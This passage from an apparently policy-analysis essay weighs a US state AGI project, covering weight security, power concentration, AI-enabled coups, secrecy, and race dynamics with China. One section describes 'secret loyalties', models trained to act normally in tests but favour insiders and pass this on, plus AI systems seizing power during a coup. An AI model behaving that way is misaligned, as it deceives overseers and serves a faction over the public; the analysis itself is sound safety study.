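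The government may be able to protect the labs without merging them. Gekker and colleagues recommend partnerships in which agencies share intelligence with labs, test their defenses and offer secure computing sites. Some of them disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to labs and might profit from the advice. Another group, which includes lab security staff and former officials, is drafting a common standard so that labs can reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough, or whether labs will need classified contracts or new legal powers.

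A single project would also be a bigger target. Hadshar and Davidson think its weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder and sooner to steal them. They therefore expect a merger to do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than from China. The Harrises warn that if saboteurs destroyed its one secure data center, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure one. Spreading the work across several states would not solve this because, according to intelligence specialists they spoke to, spies could exploit the links between sites.

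Supporters can fairly answer that time is short and security experts are scarce, so the government might be able to protect one project but not several. Hadshar and Davidson list this among the ways they could be wrong. But the answer assumes the government keeps secrets well, and its record is mixed. RAND's catalogue of past attacks includes Chinese hackers obtaining NSA hacking tools, a leak of CIA hacking tools, and the theft of federal personnel records in the largest breach of US government data.

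### Authority over superintelligence

Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up should control superintelligence. He thinks a chief executive who had it could plausibly overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would by then do most of their work. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. To restrain a government's use of nuclear weapons, they rely on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than on companies with nuclear weapons of their own. Aschenbrenner trusts those institutions because they have lasted for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

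He gives less detail about the project's own chain of command. In the joint venture he predicts, the government would reserve military uses for itself. He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that allied democracies act as a further check. Later, companies could sell civilian versions, as Boeing did when it used bomber technology in the 707 airliner. He says hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

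The Harrises share his distrust of chief executives but have less faith in existing institutions. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They would require several people to approve major decisions independently. They base this on the nuclear chain of command but recognize that the model has limits. The operator of a nuclear weapon chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using an AI system can ask it for almost anything, so the project would also need a way to check users' instructions.

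The case for public authority is strong if superintelligence is anything like a weapon, but the Fable 5 restriction showed that public authority does not require a single project. Supporters of a state project can argue that release controls are not enough, because officials had no comparable control over models used inside the labs, where an executive could use one to plan a coup. Inspectors in several labs might be enough to close that gap. A state project is the better answer only if officials would also obey the courts and Congress once they had the technology, which is what opponents of consolidation doubt most.

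### The power to stop

The best time to pause may be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens everyone's survival and safety research is especially useful. A single project could decide to pause then on its own, whereas several labs would need an agreement or an order. Hadshar and Davidson add that pooled computing power might give a single project a longer lead, and so more time to pause.

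Aschenbrenner also wants the option of using some of the lead for safety work, but his example shows how hard that would be. In his scenario, safety measurements look ambiguous and staff suggest delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A single project removes the need to persuade rival American labs to wait, but the fear of China remains. Hadshar and Davidson think a government that merged the labs to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a larger lead.

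Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a US project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, so she wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race. She also wants both leaders and technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage to begin only after the project has made a positive case that the stage is safe.

The Harrises want the project to halt development if evidence shows that superintelligence is too hard to control, and they found that researchers working on the problem rarely put the chance of losing control below 10%. But their top priority is a substantial lead over China, and they write that fear of failure must not hold the country back. In a crisis, a project leader could cite their report to justify either stopping or continuing.

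The argument that a single project could stop thus assumes that its leaders can interpret uncertain technical evidence and are willing to take the political blame for a delay. A company that pauses risks its revenue, but a president would have to explain why the country is letting China catch up. A pause would be easier to defend if China had verifiably agreed to slow down too. No national security professional the Harrises spoke to took cooperation with China seriously, although the Harrises want the project to develop technology to verify such a deal.

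## Why do other safety advocates oppose a state AGI project?

Many opponents fear that a government with the only AGI in the West would stop answering to anyone. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson develop this argument most fully in their Forethought paper on a single Western project. They compare having several labs with having only one organization that trains new frontier models, whether the government creates it by merging the labs or by closing all but the leader.

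### How one project concentrates power

A merged project would have more chips, money and researchers than any single lab, and fewer outsiders could tell if its leaders misused these resources. Rival labs have the skill to spot tampering with a model and a motive to publicize it. Because they compete for customers, they also have a commercial reason, which a monopolist lacks, to prove that their AI does not secretly favor its developer.

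The public would also lose access to strong models. Competing labs have to sell good systems early and cheaply or lose customers, but Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to share much less of its technology, which they assume will be far more powerful than chatbots. Without such systems, a newspaper or an opposition party would struggle to hold the people who had them to account. Competition does not guarantee access, though, as Anthropic showed when it kept Mythos from general release.

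A single state AGI project would grow closer to the executive branch because it could have the president's attention to itself, while several labs would have to share it. The project would gain government resources that no company has, and it and the executive branch would become less independent of each other.

A merger would concentrate power less than it seems if one private lab were going to leave the others far behind anyway. Davidson and Hadshar also describe an unlikely case in which a merger spreads power. Private labs might put the United States so far ahead that it could dominate the world, while a slow state project would let China keep pace.

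### How concentrated power could lead to a coup

Anyone trying to seize a country normally needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden described how AI could remove that obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. A single state project would make such a takeover easier.

Leaders could openly replace human staff with AI systems that obey them personally, whatever the law requires. In a project inside the executive branch, few people outside the chain of command could object. Leaders could also keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. When several labs sell models of similar quality, other people can use them for defense, but a project without competitors would never have to sell its best models.

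Secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI system toward its developers or some other small group, would be harder to notice in a state project. A few insiders might train a model to behave normally in tests but favor them in important situations, perhaps only by slanting its advice. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the government might install those successors throughout the armed forces and civil service. Experts at rival labs would have a better chance of discovering this than the project's own staff, who might be involved. Davidson and Hadshar concede that competition can also make secret loyalties easier to install, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip checks.

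A coup attempt could also lead to a loss of control over AI. The plotters would have to give AI systems real power with few people to supervise them, and the systems might use that power for their own ends. So even someone who worries only about misaligned AI has a reason to care who runs the project.

An AI-enabled coup has no precedent, and it would require AI reliable enough to replace most of the people a plotter now needs. Until such AI exists, Aschenbrenner is right that officers who refuse illegal orders are a real safeguard. But that safeguard would weaken as the project succeeded, because its AI could do more of those officers' work.

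### Forethought's verdict

Davidson and Hadshar find it "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They doubt that the benefits of a merger would justify that danger, but list seven ways they could be wrong.

| Their current view | What would count against it |
|---|---|
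| The government can secure several projects. | It turns out to be able to protect only one. |
| Regulation can restrain racing between Western labs. | Regulators cannot manage such a new field. |
| China would speed up in response to a merger. | China lacks the computing power to compete, or the US merges its labs unusually efficiently. |
| No known design makes a single project safe from coups and willing to share its AI widely. | Someone finds a robust design. |
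| Power concentration outweighs the other risks. | AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, is likely enough to matter more. |
| A very good state project is not clearly within reach. | One becomes politically possible, or the achievable arrangements with several labs prove bad. |
| A merger is avoidable. | It will happen whatever advocates do. |

The case for relying on regulation has weakened since 2024, because the White House has so far settled for voluntary pledges. But the same officials would also run a state project.

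Their estimate of misalignment risk, under 10%, also matters a great deal. A critic commenting on the paper compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some misaligned systems. One bad draw could be fatal, and a good draw a few months earlier might not provide enough protection, so the critic wanted as few draws as possible. In replies that appear to be his, Davidson answered that one good draw might also save everyone. A lab that solved alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend) could share the method or show that other systems were unsafe. He would rather have five labs, two of which had solved the problem, than one lab with a two-in-five chance of solving it. But he accepted that the critic's view could become right once AI was able to design world-ending weapons.

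Davidson later grew more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. This view is more useful than a yes or no to consolidation because it leaves room for mergers that stop short of a monopoly.

Another commenter thought the paper had missed the main attraction of a state project, that bureaucracy would slow AI down. The commenter blamed centralized funding for decades of slow progress in fusion power. One author called this a reasonable position but preferred careful work on specific risks, because general inefficiency would also make the project less competent.

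### Opposition to building AGI at all

Some safety advocates who see a high risk of misalignment oppose a state project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) thinks that if the only project allowed were a single one under tight international controls, the most likely outcome by far would be "that we all die". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. It describes current training methods, in which developers do not write a system's behavior by hand, as highly prone to producing misaligned systems.

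The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected on similar grounds when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan-style project. In his statement of 20 November 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), he called an AGI race "a suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Building such a system would threaten national security, he said, because nobody knows how to control it. He accused the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, and wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, healthcare and defense instead.

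Tegmark overstates how far experts agree. He cites a warning that AGI could cause human extinction, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but someone can believe the warning and still expect to control AGI. His argument applies to private labs as much as to the state, so it gives no reason to leave AGI with companies, and it is compatible with giving the government strong powers to stop them.

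### Secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo objects that too few people would know what was going on. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide its progress from the public, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether the AI is trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak.

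He also thinks secrecy would turn the President against whistleblowers. If a project were hidden from the President, someone who exposed its dangers might persuade the White House to shut it down. But if the President had approved the project to keep AGI from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could then suppress or discredit the warning.

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would encourage racing. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if Americans did not. The Manhattan Project, for example, hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

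Under his alternative, developers would disclose what their best internal systems can do and publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the systems are not endangering the public. They would not publish model weights, but at least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for problems. Some bad actors would learn things sooner, a drawback he thinks project leaders will exaggerate.

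Private labs can be secretive too, and Kokotajlo's scenario starts inside a company. A state project would make secrecy worse mainly because officials could classify the research, and employees who revealed it could then be prosecuted. Supporters who want a state project for its security cannot easily avoid this objection, because the strictest protections also limit who can examine the work. Monitored access to finished models would partly solve this, because outsiders could test a model without learning how the project trained it.

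### Officials' interest in safety

The leading labs employ people who worry about extinction, while a state project might have a leader who does not. One alignment researcher who commented on Davidson and Hadshar's paper expected President Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and therefore thought a US-led project launched soon would be a bad idea. Cooperation with European and other allies might put more responsible people in charge, but the researcher doubted that Trump would give up so much influence.

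The events of 2026 only partly support this worry. The Pentagon was less cautious than Anthropic in their contract dispute, but officials were more cautious than Anthropic when they restricted Fable 5. Officials may worry more about what other people could do with AI than about how they would use it themselves, although two cases are not much evidence. A state project would give such officials exclusive use of the best models.

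### Undoing a state project

The US government has reversed earlier takeovers. It returned the railroads to their owners in 1920 and later sold its shares in Conrail and General Motors. AGI might give officials the means to resist a court or an election, which none of those businesses did.

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers what would happen if AI improved itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI might be able to stop everyone else from building superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force. It could still return power to others, for example by releasing its models, but nobody could make it do so. The slower AI progress is, the less likely the first project is to gain this much power.

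Written limits on the project would not solve the problem by themselves. A monopoly could break a promise to share its models with little risk, because its customers would have no rival to turn to. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a project run by a coalition of democracies, partly because its members could physically stop the United States from taking over the data centers. But power concentration remains one of its main reservations about choosing a joint project over well-regulated private development.

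The government can merge separate labs later but may be unable to split up a project that has built superintelligence, which is a reason to delay a merger. It is not a reason to leave the labs alone, since a private lab that got far enough ahead might be just as hard to restrain. But delay leaves less time to prepare, which is why Aschenbrenner would rather start early.

### The unelected founders of private labs

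Supporters of a state project can reply that private labs also concentrate power in people nobody elected. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is an example. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders will divide the other 49.9%, so they will generally be unable to change the result even if they all vote together.

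New stock cannot dilute the founders' special share, and a founder could give away 98% of their other shares and still have a say in how to vote it. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, elects a majority of the board. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, but the public did not elect them either. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), trustees choose their own successors and the agreement governing the trust is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks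 the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Anthropic is not unusual in planning extra voting power for its founders. Mark Zuckerberg has such power at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Schneier and Sanders argue that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both presented their labs as uniquely trustworthy, and that the market then corrupted both labs.

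This reply refutes any claim that private control of AGI is democratic. Voters can remove a president at a scheduled election, but they cannot remove Anthropic's founders. However, controlling a company gives someone much less power than controlling a country. Anthropic's founders have no army or police force, and in 2026 officials restricted one of their models and banned the company from defense work. A state project would combine the labs' technology with the government's existing powers. It might also leave the founders in place, since they could keep running their companies as contractors in a joint venture. Their unelected power is a good reason for outside oversight of the labs, but a weaker reason to merge them.

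### Several labs under one government

Opponents of a merger also have to show that separate labs would restrain a government they all depend on. A single lab can expose wrongdoing if its staff can discover it and dare to speak, but denying the government a dangerous use of AI requires every capable lab to refuse.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had the money and independence to refuse the Pentagon's terms, explain its reasons in public and go to court, where it won one of its two cases. A division of a state project could have done little of this. But Anthropic's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same terms from its competitors.

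Rival labs are also limited in what they can expose, because they can test a model that is on sale but not a secret military version. Opponents of a merger hope for scrutiny like Amazon Web Services' reported warning about Fable 5, but the company took that warning to the government. To expose misconduct by officials, a lab would have to accuse the people who award its contracts and influence who may use its models. Several labs are therefore likely to check each other better than they check the government.

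The critic who used the urn comparison argued that strict regulation would amount to centralization anyway, because a central body would decide who could train what. Davidson replied that approving other people's training runs is different from having sole control of the technology. He is right as long as the labs keep enough independence to publish what they find and challenge officials in court. Without that independence, having several labs would limit the government's power much less.

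### Opposition when a takeover looks certain

Seth Herd writes in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* that some alignment researchers are certain the government will not intervene in time to matter, while others are equally certain it will. This disagreement is a poor reason to give up. More government control is very likely, so opposing all of it is probably futile, but a single merged project can still be avoided.

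If a merger became nearly certain, most advocates would make better use of their time by working on its design. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's paper pointed out that the President and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to merge the labs, but leave the details to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

Whether advocates should resist a merger or try to shape it depends partly on how likely it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that getting a good state project instead of a bad one is worth three times as much as avoiding a merger. Advocates could either cut the chance of a merger by five percentage points or raise the chance that any merger is well designed by ten. If a merger is 90% likely, design work is worth 27 points (0.9 × 10 × 3) and resistance is worth five. At 10%, design work is worth only three points, while resistance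 is still worth five. The two are equal when the chance of a merger is about 17%.

Even if opponents couldn't stop a government takeover, they might be able to shape it. They might persuade officials to keep two projects instead of one, or to let outside researchers test the models. They could also press Congress to set an end date for any merger, although that would help only if the project were still weak enough for Congress to enforce the date.

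## Do calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the race with China?

The most prominent official call for an AGI Manhattan Project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the bipartisan commission voted for the report. Critics feared that such a call would push China into a race it had not yet joined.

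### What the commission asked for

The commission proposed that Congress authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the defense secretary give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority grade for defense orders, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first. These two measures were less radical than the talk of racing. They amounted to a very large procurement program with first claim on scarce equipment, and would not merge the labs or buy them. Neither measure dealt with how anyone would control the resulting system.

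The chapter behind the recommendation, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes China's aims in general terms. China's leaders want to lead the world in science and technology, find new sources of growth, stop depending on foreign "chokepoint" technologies and prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. They also want AI for the military, for example in unmanned vehicles and decision-making. The chapter mentions Project 596, the national program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, so Beijing has run a crash program before. But the commission judged that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models.

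A government can want all these things without trying to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing towards it. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, called the evidence "threadbare". The article found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommended that the United States build it. China's 2017 AI plan does aim to lead the world by 2030, but its target was an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, close to ordinary market forecasts.

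One reader of the article objected that a public plan from 2017 was poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024. That is a fair objection. China could have had a secret program, and the commission could have kept its best evidence for a classified annex. But the commission's job is to look for threats from China, so its failure to publish any evidence of an AGI program is some reason to doubt that one existed. Washington has overestimated rivals before, first on a German atomic bomb and later on Soviet missiles.

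The commission has since put other matters first. In 2025 its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also urged Congress to start a national effort in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper from March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but warns that China could gain an advantage even if the United States succeeds in limiting China's computing power, because Chinese factories that use AI generate data that improves the AI.

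The AI proposals in the November 2026 report are narrower still. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) before sensitive uses. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that American AI needs. The summary does not include an AGI project. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, whom Axios interviewed about the AGI proposal in February 2025, were the commission's chair and vice chair when it published the 2026 report, so the change is not due to new leadership with other views.

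### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that they make it a terrible idea. The first assumption is that whichever state builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, which against a nuclear power means being able to prevent retaliation. The second is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

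If so, China would see a successful American project as a threat to its existence. Before the project finished, it might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Better security would not solve this, because China would have more reason to attack if its spies could no longer steal the research it needs to keep pace.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger, and each undercuts the case for racing:

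- China might not have noticed how much superintelligence matters. But then the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress. But construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. But that requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

A decisive advantage would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so only a very rapid jump would put one country decisively ahead. Such a jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens, which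 could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

The argument works best against people who want a state project in order to dominate China. It has less force against those who want the project to keep model weights from terrorists or to stop American companies racing each other. It also depends on AI giving the leading country a decisive advantage. If AI made that country much stronger but left nuclear deterrence intact, China would have less reason to attack and the United States would have less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general technological lead, which they think need not start such a race.

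### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better model. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but would rather race than be left behind.

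The table gives an illustration with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose holding back is worth 4 to China if the United States also holds back and 0 if the United States races, while racing is worth 3 and 1 in the same two cases. Let p be China's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. The expected value is then 4p for holding back and 1 + 2p for racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, the values are 2.4 and 2.2, and China holds back. If a prominent American call for a Manhattan Project then lowers p to 0.4, the values become 1.6 and 1.8, and China races. Seeing this, the United States would have reason to race too, and the people who made the call would feel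 vindicated.

The effect of a call depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman point out that the more two sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence they need in each other. If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 4, China holds back whenever p, its confidence in American restraint, is above one in eight, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 changes nothing. If mutual restraint stays at 4 but racing alone is worth 3.9, p must be about 0.91 for China to hold back, so it would have been racing before anyone made the call. A call can change China's decision only if the payoffs put the threshold between the values of p before and after the call, and nobody outside Beijing knows whether China's leaders see the payoffs that way.

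A more basic objection is that leaders may value racing alone above mutual restraint. If the 3s in the table become 5s, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma and China races whatever it believes. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are supposed to rule out that preference, but leaders may not share their fears. A president or party leader who expects to command superintelligence might not see concentrated power as a danger, and one who trusts the engineers will discount the risk of losing control.

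An example in *The Manhattan Trap* itself shows how a rational state could choose to race. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers no better than losing control. Building therefore looks less risky to the United States, even though it endangers everyone.

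Katzke and Futerman propose verification, because neither side would have a reason to cheat if inspectors could show it that the other was holding back. They note that arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because training it would require enormous data centers that satellites can spot, and because a state that has not yet built it does not depend on it. But companies now run enormous data centers for ordinary business, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed less computing power.

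Another way to reduce the pressure is to make being left behind less frightening. The reader who criticized the *Obsolete* article suggested that anyone calling for an American race should add that the United States would share the benefits with the world. If China believed this and valued being left behind at 2 instead of 0, holding back would beat racing at every value of p. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

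### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also warns that a Manhattan Project would provoke China. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival take sole control of superintelligence. A threatened power could spy on the rival's project, quietly corrupt its training runs, hack its data centers and power supply, or bomb them as a last resort. They say a huge American project would be impossible to hide and would give China a clear target.

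Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If Washington and Beijing each know that the other can wreck a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to attempt one. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Meanwhile, they would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and have the United States compete in ordinary ways, such as making more chips at home. Katzke and Futerman think the same attacks would be likely to start a war, so they would prefer a treaty.

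The main criticism is that neither side could tell when to act. A state would have to strike before its rival finished, judging from outside how close the rival was, whereas nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack. Much AI progress comes from better software, and satellite images would show little of it. China might attack an ordinary training run or miss the one that mattered. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, since backup copies and researchers' knowledge would survive.

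This criticism makes stable deterrence less plausible, but it does not make a state project safer, because uncertainty makes a mistaken attack more likely. A private lab close to superintelligence would threaten China just as much, and a supporter of a state project could argue that only the government can defend such a lab. But an official program that declares it aims to win adds to the risk, especially if it gathers the work at one site.

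### Whether a longer lead would buy time

A longer lead over China could give the United States time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner wants. With a two-year lead, it could spend a year on safety and still finish first, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. On this view, an early and highly public American effort is the cautious choice.

Davidson and Hadshar think a merger might extend the US lead, but that gain could disappear if China sped up or stole more US technology, or if the project lost the innovation that comes from competition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States is 12 months ahead and a merger adds eight months. If reorganizing the labs delays US work by three months and China gains six by trying harder, the lead falls to 11 months. With the same delay but no Chinese speedup, the lead grows to 17 months.

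China's ability to speed up is therefore crucial, and computing power limits it most. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee on China, described American data centers reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has better chips and can produce many more of them. It puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's and rising.

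These figures suggest that China could not match the largest American training runs just by trying harder, which helps Aschenbrenner's case. Chan testified that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. But the existing lead also makes a state project less necessary. *Astral Codex Ten* uses the gap to argue that the United States can adopt safety rules and stay ahead. If a tenfold advantage does not make US officials feel safe about slowing down, a larger one may not either.

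The lead in models is also smaller than the lead in chips. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier at a low price. It attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which can be done by training on those models' answers. Extra chips would not stop this. A state project could protect its lead by selling nothing, but that would deny the public strong models.

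### Beijing's response so far

In its public diplomacy, China has asked for cooperation. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi asked for joint work on AI risks while Trump opposed global regulation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, referred to a relationship of "strategic stability" and said the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan to build it. The next day the US treasury secretary said the two men had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi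 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These statements show that the 2024 call did not end diplomacy on AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what China is building. A trailing country benefits when the leading one slows down, so Xi would have reason to urge coordination whether or not he was running a secret project.

The way China organizes its labs is better evidence because it is hard to fake. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) describes brutal competition among Chinese AI companies. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", which implies that the state guides many developers without merging them. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress because of both the constraints they face and Beijing's policies.

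The Chinese companies are still not independent of the state. The House Committee on Homeland Security calls their release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries depend on China. But giving away the weights of strong models would be an odd strategy for a government running an AGI Manhattan Project, because such a government would want to gather its best researchers and chips in one place and keep the results secret. China could have a secret program as well, although it would compete with these companies for scarce chips.

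China has not visibly copied the commission's proposal, but the United States has not carried it out either. Because Beijing has had no American AGI project to respond to, its restraint over the past two years is poor evidence of how it would react to one.

### Talk, export controls and spending

Before the commission made its recommendation, Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that presenting AI as a contest between "us" and "them" wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join a dangerous race. Such rhetoric could do this by making Chinese leaders pay more attention to AGI or by convincing them that the United States will not hold back. The first effect was probably stronger in 2024 than it is now, since Chinese leaders already know that AI matters.

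There is a small piece of evidence that Beijing pays attention to the commission. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that commission members could not get many of the meetings they wanted when they visited China in July 2026 for the first time in seven years. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator. But he linked this to years of recommendations for closer scrutiny of Chinese technology, supply chains and research, and did not mention the AGI proposal.

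Export controls are a more likely cause of Chinese effort. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, two years before the recommendation. In March 2023, China's State Council said that foreign "containment" required faster progress towards technological self-reliance, according to the USCC's own chapter. Beijing had already been pursuing self-reliance for years, so even the controls probably strengthened an existing policy more than they created one. The controls give China a reason to build its own chips, but they also make it harder for China to train large models in the meantime.

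An official in Beijing trying to judge whether the United States is racing would learn more from American companies' AI investments than from a Manhattan Project proposal that Congress has not funded. Chan cites an estimate that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. He also cites a September 2025 report that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, would spend more than the $50 billion it had planned.

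The three causes are hard to separate because talk can lead to controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the American dispute over how strictly to limit China's access to chips centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. People who persuade Washington that AGI will decide the balance of power may therefore get tighter controls, which China would notice, even if they never get a Manhattan Project. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that in November analysts already counted new American limits on AI chips among the threats to the improved US-China relationship.

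The causal evidence is weak because there was only one prominent recommendation, it came during a chip dispute and an investment boom, and outsiders cannot read the Chinese government's internal discussions. A fair guess is that calls for a Manhattan Project have so far had a small effect on China, probably encouraging it to race more, and that an actual project would have a much larger effect. Internal Chinese documents citing American AGI proposals would be a good reason to raise the estimate of the calls' effect. So would a change in Chinese policy soon after a prominent American call, if the US had not tightened its chip controls around the same time.

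The risk that a call for a state project will intensify the race also depends on who makes it and what they ask for. An independent researcher who wants a state project to improve security gives Beijing little reason to expect a race, but a president who announced a project to beat China would give it strong reason to expect one. Such an announcement would also make it harder to negotiate the kind of verified slowdown that the AI Futures Project's plan relies on.

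## What forms of state involvement stop short of nationalization?

Proposals for state involvement short of nationalization differ in who decides what a lab may build, who owns the lab, and what the state can stop. They also differ in how much they would reduce the risks of loss of control, misuse and theft, war, and concentrated power.

### Combining policy levers

Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* sorts its policy levers into four groups.

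| Group | A light lever | A heavy lever |
|---|---|---|
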